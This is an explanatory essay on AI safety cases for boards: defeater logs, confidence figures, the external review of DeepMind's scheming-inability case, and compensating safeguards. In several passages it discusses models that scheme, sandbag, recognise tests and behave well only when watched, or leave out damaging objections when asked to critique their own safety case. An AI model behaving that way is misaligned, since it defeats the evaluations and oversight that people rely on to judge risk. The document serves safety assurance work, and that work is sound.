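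Goodenough and colleagues then measure confidence by counting doubts. If a team has raised n doubts and eliminated i of them, its confidence is "i out of n", written i|n. For the claim that the keypad markings of a medical device are unambiguous, they find six specific doubts and eliminate four, so confidence is 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the people in the trials may not have been typical users and that the trial conditions may not have been typical.

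Goodenough and colleagues warn that expressions such as 4|6 and 18|20 aren't fractions and have little or nothing to do with the probability that a claim is true, though readers will naturally turn them into 67 and 90 percent. Suppose two teams have each raised 20 doubts about a filter and eliminated 18, so both report 18|20. The first team's remaining doubts concern small gaps in the test records, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overturning the claim. The second team may have tested the wrong version of the filter, and may have overlooked a common way of disguising requests. Each of those doubts has a 30 percent chance of overturning the claim. If the doubts are independent and nothing else is wrong, the probability that the claim is true is about 99.8 percent for the first team and 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) for the second.

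The count is also easy to inflate. The second team could invent 20 trivial objections, eliminate them in an afternoon and report 38|40. A team that made little effort, raised only five doubts and eliminated them all would report 5|5, which in this notation means total confidence.

Goodenough and colleagues say that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that they care mainly about the doubts left over. A board should ask for each of those doubts to be named. It can also adopt their rule that a successful test means nothing until somebody says which doubt it removes. For example, if a filter passes 10,000 automated checks that all use the same obvious wording, the checks have removed only one doubt.

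### Which doubts to investigate first

A team with fifty open doubts and a launch date needs an order of work. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the reasoning, because Assurance 2.0 puts logical soundness first. Next come doubts that would force the biggest changes if they proved right, since those changes could waste work done in the meantime. Each remaining doubt gets a score:

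priority = (probability that the doubt proves right + effect on the top claim) ÷ effort needed to settle it

Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the team can weight the inputs differently. The effect is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt.

Barrett and colleagues use invented figures to try the formula on part of a safety case for cyberattacks. The claim is that a company will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. One doubt is that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, and the other is that executives under pressure to keep the system running might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting the detection doubt would raise confidence in the claim from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the shutdown doubt would raise it to 0.20. The detection doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38, and the shutdown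 doubt scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first.

A weakness of the formula is that the detection doubt would still score 1.25 and come first even if refuting it had no effect on the claim. Barrett and colleagues notice that the effects are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the choice of weights matters. Multiplying probability by effect would probably work better than adding them, because a doubt with no effect would then score zero.

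Directors should see the open doubts in order of their effect on the conclusion, with the effort needed to settle each shown separately. Dividing effect by effort makes sense for a team planning its month, but it would mislead a board. A doubt about sandbagging could overturn most of a safety case, yet the formula would rank it lower because it could take a year to settle.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

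The most detailed public example of a search for defeaters is the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Robin Bloomfield, a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, helped design and write the review, so it was also a demonstration of his method.

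Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope of the case, drew up its own model of the system, and worked out ways the AI model could cause harm. Two reviewers went through the argument element by element, each taking one branch and then criticizing the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already noted 10. The team then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. In these, the team objected to the safety case's reliance on behavioral tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about the organization that built the model and would run it.

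DeepMind argues that severe harm would require both situational awareness and stealth, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The reviewers found problems with both claims.

On the first half, they objected that a model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and that a model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. DeepMind had also assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" to support this, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. The analogy is doubtful because an AI system can work much faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can check.

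The second half depends on tests, and fewer of them were independent than it seemed. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but gave no argument for ruling this out.

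These concerns left a much narrower claim than the one in DeepMind's diagram, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text covers only harm through scheming, and its abstract uses "almost certainly incapable" instead of "could not". The claim applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, though the reviewers described a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

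| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reviewers' judgment of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show the stealth or awareness that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate support |
| It lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use | Weak support |

A board deciding on a release would need the second claim. The first is closer to what the tests measured.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind hadn't analyzed how critical the claims were or how much confidence they needed. Without that analysis, nobody can say whether moderate support is enough, as it might reasonably be for a claim that the model rarely gives bad restaurant advice. The reviewers themselves judged the case highly critical, based on how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and whether anyone could control it once it began. They concluded that a comparable result in the car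 or aviation industry would trigger the strictest requirements. They didn't estimate confidence in the top claim, because they thought the argument had to be sound first.

DeepMind had described its own defeaters as important but said the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks. They objected that it had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

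It isn't clear that DeepMind ever used this case to decide on a release. It may have been exploratory research, and the reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind may also have internal documents that answer some of the objections. But a director who received only the published case would have been in the same position as the reviewers, and would probably have had less than their three months to study it.

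### Using language models to find objections

Four person-months is a lot of work, but it may be possible to automate some of it. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) evaluated 171 defeaters that a language model generated for two industrial safety cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The developers of those cases confirmed 25 percent of the defeaters, about 43, as reasonable doubts or actual errors.

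Viger (2025) reported further results in a talk also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. About 52 percent of the generated defeaters specified what was wrong, where and why. About 5 percent were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Eight practitioners also used the system while developing safety cases and added about 32 percent of its suggestions. In that study, the humans and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed.

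Using a language model to search for objections is fairly safe, because its mistakes mostly create false doubts. Viger points out that a false doubt leads to too much caution, whereas a false reassurance could get somebody hurt. Engineers do lose time on suggestions that lead nowhere, as most did in the 2024 study. Today's models are much stronger than the models of 2024 and would probably do better.

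An AI developer faces two particular risks when it uses a model to search for objections. The model can produce hundreds of trivial doubts in minutes, which would make any count of eliminated doubts even less meaningful. And if the developer asks a model to criticize the safety case for that same model, it is relying on the model's honesty, and a scheming model could leave out the most important objection. Using another company's model would reduce this second risk, and human reviewers should search separately in any case.

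### Who chooses the doubts

A developer that runs its own search for objections also decides which ones to raise. It can fill a log with objections it knows how to answer and leave out the one that would delay the launch. Confirmation bias can cause this without anyone intending it. Barrett and colleagues warn that this bias may lead a team to choose tests that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability.

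The DeepMind review gives some idea of how much a developer can miss. DeepMind had been unusually open about its doubts, but it had noted only half of the 20 defeaters.

Barrett and colleagues compare the remedy to a trial, where nobody expects the defense lawyer to be impartial because the prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that the team first attack its own case, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on the case should attack it next, and then outsiders should. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had a different mindset, with no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

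External reviewers can still absorb the developer's view of the problem. If they start with the developer's list of doubts, they will tend to discuss the items on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that reviewers work out the routes to harm, decide how critical the case is, pick its weakest parts and estimate the residual risk before reading the developer's assessment of each.

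The DeepMind reviewers couldn't follow this advice completely, because the paper they started from already contained DeepMind's own doubts. A company can avoid this problem by giving outsiders only a description of the system and the top claim, and collecting their doubts in writing before sharing the safety case and the log. A doubt that appears only on the outsiders' list deserves a director's attention, because the company either missed it or chose not to write it down.

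This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection. The developer usually still chooses the reviewers and decides what they may see, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had much closer contact with Anthropic than these reviewers had with DeepMind. Time is also a constraint, since some auditors will have only a month before the January board meetings. Four people working full-time could do four person-months of review in that time.

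### An entry in the defeater log

A defeater log has one entry for each doubt. Directors don't need to read hundreds of entries. They should see every doubt that is still open or that the company has accepted, and any refuted doubt about a claim that many scenarios depend on. The rest should be available on request.

The company should never delete an entry, because doubts can return. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) suggests that when new evidence contradicts a claim, a team can "uneliminate" a doubt it had closed. If a user gets past the chat website's filter with a trick the team thought it had blocked, the team should reopen the old entry with its history intact.

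The invented entry below resembles one of the defeaters from the DeepMind review, which was that leaked credentials or overly powerful accounts might give a model access that the safety case assumed it would have to obtain for itself. In this entry, an outsider benefits from the same sort of weakness. The doubt proved right, so the company changed the system and recorded what was left as a residual doubt.

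| Field | Entry for the chat website |
|---|---|
| Doubt, in one sentence | Someone with a stolen staff password could use the model without going through the filter. |
| What it attacks | The evidence that nobody can reach the model except through the filter. The security firm reviewed the servers but not staff accounts. |
| What depends on it | Nearly every misuse scenario. |
| Who raised it | An outside reviewer, on January 5, before seeing the company's log. |
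| Investigation | The security team found 40 staff accounts with direct access to the model. A password alone was enough for 31 of them. |
| Result | The doubt was right. |
| What changed | On January 12 the company closed 34 accounts and required a physical security key for the other 6. The security firm then spent a week trying to get in with real staff passwords, and failed. |
| What remains | One of the six employees could misuse the access, or a thief could steal both a password and a key. |
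| Consequence if it happens | Someone could question the unfiltered model for up to a day, until the next check of the access records. This could give serious help toward a weapon. |
| Likelihood | Less than 1 in 10,000 a year for serious harm. This is the judgment of two security engineers, not a measurement. |
| Why the company accepts it | A few employees must have access to repair the model. The remaining doubt is minor, including when added to the other doubts about this claim. |
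| Effect on the register | The risk that someone bypasses the filter stays argued. It was unresolved from January 5 until the new tests ended on January 19. |
| Owner and decision | The head of security accepted the residual doubt on January 20. |
| When to reopen it | On April 20, or earlier if a seventh person gets access, a key goes missing or the records show an unexplained login. |

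## Putting a confidence figure on an argued claim

Once a claim has survived a search for defeaters, directors may reasonably ask how sure the company is of it. "Fairly sure" is a poor answer, because people understand such phrases differently. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. A number avoids that problem, but it can make a guess look like a measurement.

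A confidence figure is a degree of belief. If a company is 95 percent confident in a claim, the people who examined the case would risk $19 to win $1 by betting that the claim is true. The claim may contain a probability of its own, as in "we are 95 percent confident that the chance of a serious incident is below 1 in 10,000 a year".

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose a top claim needs 20 lower claims to be true, and the company is 99 percent confident in each. The remaining 1 percent is its doubt about that claim. The chance that at least one of the 20 is false can't be more than the 20 doubts added together, which is 0.20. The company can therefore be at least 80 percent confident that all 20 are true. In general:

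confidence that all n claims are true ≥ 1 − (doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt n)

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is zero.

This bound, called the sum of doubts, holds however the claims are related. If no two of them could be false together, confidence is exactly 80 percent. If a single mistake would make all 20 false and nothing else could make any of them false, confidence is 99 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby list the bound as needing no assumption about dependence, but Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it requires independent claims.

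Multiplying the 20 confidences gives 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. This assumes independence, which is hard to defend when the same people ran most of the tests. Without that assumption, the combined confidence is still at least 0.80, so the extra two percentage points are hardly worth arguing for.

The two methods differ more when the doubts are large. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example, confidence was 48 percent in the first step, detecting a new kind of attack, 81 percent in revising the safety case, and 56 percent in taking the model offline. The doubts add up to 1.15, so the bound is zero, while multiplying the confidence figures gives 22 percent. (The earlier example of ranking doubts used 0.17 because it also allowed for delays between the steps.) Bloomfield and Rushby point out that multiplication is exactly right here, and that this doesn't depend on the steps being independent.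 Each figure already assumes that the previous step succeeded, because a developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected.

Both methods require very high confidence in each claim to produce a high overall figure. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of a safety case with seven parts needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall. A case with 40 necessary claims would need nearly 99.9 percent in each. Few claims about how people or AI models will behave justify that much confidence. The methods can also give careful work a lower figure, because a team that writes down five assumptions it had ignored now has five more doubts to add. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both methods but now reserve them for particular kinds of argument and for spotting weak claims.

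### Matching the formula to the argument

In their new method, Bloomfield and Rushby first consider why a conclusion rests on several claims. The claims might each be necessary, cover different parts of a problem, or give separate reasons to believe the same thing. Logic requires every claim to be true in all three cases, but they think confidence should depend on how much doubt about the conclusion each claim removes.

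The calculation starts with the claims that rest directly on a test. Each gets the probability that it is true given the test result, such as 99.4 percent for Model A's harmlessness after the specialists' test, or 92 percent for Model B's after the quiz. Each claim higher in the argument then gets a figure that combines those of the claims below it. The table shows the results for three claims held with 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence.

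| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 0.89 for the second claim if the first is true and 0.95 for the third if both are | 0.76 |
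| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they may overlap completely | Take the highest | At least 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt about the conclusion is 150 times larger in the top row than in the bottom row. A director who hears "99.7 percent" should ask which calculation produced it.

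The bottom row applies to what engineers call diverse evidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the doubts of 5 and 10 percent are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5 percent, which leaves 99.5 percent confidence. The method then multiplies this by the confidence in any condition that the step relies on. If the team is only 90 percent confident that the two techniques are diverse, the result drops to about 90 percent. This seems too harsh, because testing alone gave 95 percent, and that evidence still counts if the techniques share a weakness. The row that takes the highest figure gives a better floor.

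The weighted average needs more care. It works for an event that falls into exactly one category, such as the next forbidden request to the chat website's filter. If 90 percent of such requests are in English and the filter blocks 99 percent of those but only 60 percent of the rest, it will block about 95 percent overall. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the average for arguments that cover a list of hazards. But for a claim that all ten threat scenarios are under control, the average can be high even when confidence in one scenario is low, so the sum of doubts is safer.

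### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. The team supplies a probability for each circle under every combination of the things that affect it, and software calculates the remaining probabilities. Networks are useful when claims share a possible cause of failure.

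Suppose two tests of a filter each have a 5 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the chance that both tests were misleading would be 0.25 percent. But suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the company gave both test teams the wrong version of the filter, which would make both results worthless. If each test's 5 percent includes that shared risk, the chance that both are misleading is about 2.1 percent, roughly eight times as high.

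Bloomfield and Rushby build a small network for software testing, with invented figures. In it, a program that passes its tests is 99.5 percent likely to be correct, but an incorrect program would pass 33 percent of the time. Under the network's assumptions, a program is already about 98.5 percent likely to be correct before testing, so passing the tests adds only about one percentage point. Adding a check on whether the specification can be tested cuts the pass rate for incorrect programs to 13 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby value this kind of "what if" exercise more than the figures, and recommend networks only for parts of an argument with complicated dependencies.

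Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. A reviewer might assign 0.7 to "the filter works", 0.1 to "the filter doesn't work" and 0.2 to "I can't tell". The belief that the filter works is then 0.7, and the plausibility that it works is 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that it doesn't. With ordinary probabilities, the reviewer would have to divide the 0.2 between the two answers.

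That makes the theory attractive for AI, where ignorance is common. Combining several reviewers' judgments or pieces of evidence is difficult, however. The original rule for doing so assumes the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many replacements without settling on one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the reasoning built on that evidence. A company can still use the theory's basic idea by reporting its confidence as a range, such as "between 0.7 and 0.9".

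### What a clean test record supports

Some confidence figures come from counting. Suppose testers send the chat website's filter 300 forbidden requests, chosen at random from the kinds that real users send, and it blocks them all. A filter with a true failure rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is less than 5 percent if p is above about 1 percent. The test therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate.

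The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials run without a failure. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

A 1 percent failure rate may be much worse than it sounds. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

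The calculation requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one trial. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case similarly counted its eleven situational awareness tests as about three. With three independent trials and no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 63 percent.

The trials must also be representative of real use. A model that recognizes tests breaks this assumption, because it may behave well only when tested. Suppose such a model recognizes 270 of 300 trials. It would have passed those 270 however dangerous it was, so they provide no evidence about its behavior in use. The other 30 support an upper bound of about 9.5 percent, and even that assumes they resemble real use in every way that matters. If the model recognizes all 300, the tests give no bound at all. The company seldom knows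 how many trials its model recognized, and running 30,000 more of the same kind wouldn't help.

Deliberate attackers cause a related problem because they look for the kind of request that the filter handles worst. A bound based on ordinary users' requests therefore doesn't apply to them.

### Allowing for a wrong argument

A risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the overall probability has two parts:

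P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a company estimates a 0.0001 chance of serious harm a year and is 95 percent confident in its argument. If the argument is wrong, the company thinks the chance would be 0.01. The overall chance is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006. This is six times the claimed figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

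Even if the argument is wrong, harm may not follow. To estimate the probability of harm in that case, the company can ask how likely it would have thought harm was if nobody had written the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same calculation, using an estimate of the risk without the argument.

Sometimes nobody can give such an estimate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what follows when an expert makes a claim about a probability and can state their confidence in it. The most conservative assumption is that failure is certain if the claim is false. With a claimed probability y and a doubt x, the formula becomes (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy. For the company in the example, the worst case is about 0.05, or 500 times its original estimate.

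| Confidence in the argument for 0.0001 | If harm has probability 0.01 when the argument is wrong | If harm is certain when the argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.00011 | 0.0011 |

A bolder claim doesn't improve the worst-case bound. If the company claimed 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10,000, still with 95 percent confidence, the bound would stay at 0.05. To lower the bound to 0.001 with the 1 in 10,000 claim, the company would need about 99.91 percent confidence in its argument.

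Ord and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone can be so sure of a complicated argument. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments failed.

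Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation. For an AI company, the theory might be that an AI system needs stealth to do severe harm, and the model might be a description of how staff will use and supervise the system. If the company is 98 percent confident in the theory, 98 percent confident in the description given the theory, and 99 percent confident in its calculations, it is about 95 percent confident in the whole argument.

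When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any error in it will mean that the true risk is higher, because there is hardly any room below the estimate. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that an error in an arbitrary estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

The company can't remove the correction completely, but it can shrink it with a second argument. Suppose it finds another argument for the 0.0001 figure that relies on different evidence and assumptions, and is 95 percent confident in that one too. If errors in the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent, and the estimate falls from 0.0006 to about 0.000125. When most of the estimated risk comes from doubt about the argument, adding a second one would help more than refining the original figure.

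### Asking language models for the figures

Many of the inputs to these formulas are opinions. The Delphi method is an established way to collect opinions from experts. Each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of what the others said, and can then revise the estimate, usually over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues tried the method with a language model in place of the experts.

They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event and then saw the group's results. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

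The team tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known. The method was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The humans had access to later news than the model did, sometimes by more than six months. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions that the group got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

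Barrett and colleagues then used the method on eight doubts about a cyberattack safety case. The method gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of proving right. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, which was that a model might scheme and get around the fine-tuning that testers use to bring out its abilities. Across ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 percentage points.

The method can produce consistent figures and did well on one set of forecasting questions, but these results don't show that its figures for safety claims are accurate, because nobody knows the right answers for the eight doubts. Good calibration on world events may not carry over to questions about a company's servers or a model's hidden abilities. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If 30 percent of events happen, for example, answering "30 percent" every time gives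 perfect calibration.

The 50 copies also share the same training, so they can all make the same mistake and aren't independent experts. Assigning one the role of an economist doesn't give it an economist's knowledge. Newer models would probably forecast better, but copies of the same model would still share mistakes. Barrett and colleagues expect companies to keep using human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

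### Graydon and Holloway's critique

A formula can give a silly answer even with good inputs. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods in a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They altered the examples that each method's inventors had used and checked whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't lend itself to alteration.

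Graydon and Holloway applied one method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, to an argument covering 21 hazards, with good evidence for each. It gave the safety claim a confidence figure of 0.80. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the hazard was still there, the figure fell only to 0.77, so a reader could have missed the problem.

Next, they kept the bad evidence but described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence for it hadn't changed, yet the rating fell to 0.08. A developer could have raised it again simply by dividing the hazards up.

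Another method used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in an argument that a system was safe because its makers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete was set at 85 percent, the resulting confidence in safety was 89.5 percent. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the first figure to 0.1 percent, the second fell only to 86.4 percent. Somebody who is almost certain that the list is incomplete shouldn't be that confident that the system is safe.

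Graydon and Holloway accepted that the underlying probability theory may be fine, but objected that nobody had shown that these uses of it give trustworthy results. Most of the methods' inventors offered a single example with a plausible answer. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students, whose judgments had also helped set the method's parameters, and an opinion survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that developers had no good reason to rely on the methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

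Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence in an argument only after judging it logically sound, which includes looking for defeaters and checking that every claim is justified. The hazard with bad evidence and the hazard list that almost nobody believed was complete would each have stopped the assessment before that calculation. Their formula also handles the second example better. It multiplies 90 percent confidence in the hazard claims by confidence in the list, which gives 76.5 percent for the original example and 0.09 percent for the altered one.

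This handles the extreme cases well, but it can miss milder ones. Suppose reviewers accept 20 necessary claims as true, with 99 percent confidence in 19 of them and 80 percent in the last. An equally weighted average gives 98 percent, while adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of only 61 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend the stricter methods as an extra check, and a company that reports an average should report the sum of doubts beside it.

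Bloomfield and Rushby's reply also doesn't meet the demand for validation. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with mathematics and worked examples, which can't answer those questions. Frontier AI's record is too short to compare scores with accidents, but a company could run the other two checks in a few weeks by giving the same safety case to several teams. Practitioners are also skeptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues describe, 13 people viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

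For a frontier developer, the rule about sound arguments may matter more than any of the formulas. The DeepMind reviewers gave no figure for the top claim because of this rule. Other developers whose safety cases have gaps can't properly put a number on their top claims either, although they may be able to for narrower claims.

### When to give no number

A developer should give no confidence figure for a claim in any of these situations:

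- A defeater that could overturn the claim is still open, or the claim doesn't follow from the ones below it.
- One of the necessary inputs is a guess that the evidence barely limits. If three well-informed people say 50, 90 and 99 percent, their average mainly reflects who was in the room.
- The figure depends on a clean test record, and the company can't show that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

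The company should be similarly cautious about the probability of harm. Unless it can say how likely harm would be if its argument were wrong, it shouldn't report the uncorrected 0.0001 as its estimate. It can give the range from 0.0001 to 0.05 and explain that the upper end is a worst case.

There is a serious objection to leaving numbers out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to work with experts' imprecise and disputed probability estimates, and that they have no alternative when they must make a decision. A board that approves a launch has implicitly decided that the risk is low enough, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Directors may also take a missing figure to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

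Rough figures can still be useful for comparisons. If the sum of doubts falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after a month's work on the filter, the case has probably improved, even though nobody should take "80 percent confident" literally. Bloomfield and Rushby favor this use of their method, and their 2022 report recommended probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for assessing the doubts that remain. That recommendation is a reason for caution in putting numbers on claims about biological weapons, where directors will most want them.

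A company can also work backward from the decision to the confidence it requires. Suppose the board would refuse to launch if the yearly chance of serious harm were above 0.001. If the claimed risk is 0.0001, and the chance of harm is 0.01 if the argument is wrong, the launch requires at least 91 percent confidence in the argument. Experts who can't choose between 93 and 97 percent may still agree that their confidence is above 91. If they can't agree even on that, the directors know that the launch depends on a judgment that the evidence doesn't settle. If harm would be certain when the argument is wrong, the required confidence rises to 99.91 percent, and it's hard to see how any current safety case for a frontier model could justify that.

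## Crediting safeguards that stand in for a missing argument

A company that can't make its safety argument strong enough to justify a launch can hold the model back, or it can add a safeguard that would limit the harm even if the argument is wrong. Adding a safeguard is often reasonable, but it is easy to abuse because every product already has safeguards, and somebody can usually find one that sounds relevant to the gap in the argument.

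### What makes a safeguard a compensating measure

Most safeguards are ordinary controls, such as staff passwords, which a company would use even if its safety argument had no gaps. A safeguard is a compensating measure only if it addresses a gap the company has named, it has an end date, and someone has shown that it limits the harm the missing argument was supposed to cover.

The safety argument for the chat website doesn't cover a novice who splits a weapons project into innocent-looking questions. Management could truthfully tell directors that it had tightened security around the model's files, but that improvement would do nothing to stop this novice. Reviewing account histories does address the harm, but the company won't know how well until it tests the reviews. It could plant 50 accounts that each spread a mock project over several weeks. If reviewers catch 45, the miss rate is 10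 percent, with a 95 percent upper bound of about 20 percent.

A stopgap needs an end date because it removes the pressure to fix the original problem. Once the reviews are running, the missing argument no longer delays launches, and the people who would have finished it move on to other work.

AI companies are already familiar with this idea. An October 2024 safeguards plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, describes vetting trusted partners as a "compensating control" when a partner's work calls for different safeguards from the standard ones.

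### Payment cards and nuclear plants

Companies that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS. A company that can't meet a requirement, for a documented technical or business reason, may use a substitute called a compensating control if it fills in a worksheet. The worksheet covers why the company can't comply, the substitute control, the purpose both controls serve, any added risk, how someone checked that the substitute works, and how the company will maintain it. Assessors re-examine the substitute every year.

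An example published with an earlier version of the standard describes a company whose servers all required a login as "root", the account with full administrator powers. Because everyone shared that account, nobody could tell who had done what. The company had its staff log in under their own names and use a command that grants administrator powers and records each use. This serves the original purpose of tracing every action to a person.

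AI developers could copy two of the standard's rules. First, a compensating control must go beyond what the standard already requires, so a company can't count one control twice. If the safety argument for a model already relies on training it to refuse dangerous requests, that training can't also fill a gap in the argument. Second, since version 4.0, a compensating control can't make up for a task the company failed to do in the past.

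US nuclear plants have much tighter deadlines. A plant keeps emergency diesel generators in case it loses outside power. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications, an operator with one generator out of service must check the outside power supply within an hour, and then every eight hours. Within 24 hours, it must establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or start it to show that it works. If the first generator isn't working again within 72 hours, the operator must shut the reactor down, although some plants have been allowed longer.

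For less urgent faults, a plant can use what the commission calls a compensatory measure, such as posting a worker to open a valve by hand when the automatic system has degraded. The plant has to check that the measure doesn't cause trouble elsewhere. The commission also expects quicker repairs when a plant depends on such a measure, because needing one suggests the equipment is in worse condition.

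Temporary measures can last for years. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office criticized nuclear plants' long reliance on interim fire precautions, often patrols by staff watching for smoke, in place of repairs.

A nuclear plant operator knows what a repaired generator looks like, but an AI developer may never complete its missing argument, particularly if each new model is more capable than the last. The end date for relying on a substitute safeguard should therefore be the day the developer must complete the argument, retest the safeguard and renew its use, or withdraw the product. The developer also needs to set a default in case nobody decides, because a software product normally keeps running, whereas a nuclear plant shuts down by default.

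### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, a package of measures against weapons misuse and theft of the model. The package included classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had ruled out for every earlier model that it could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but concluded that it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could give such help, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

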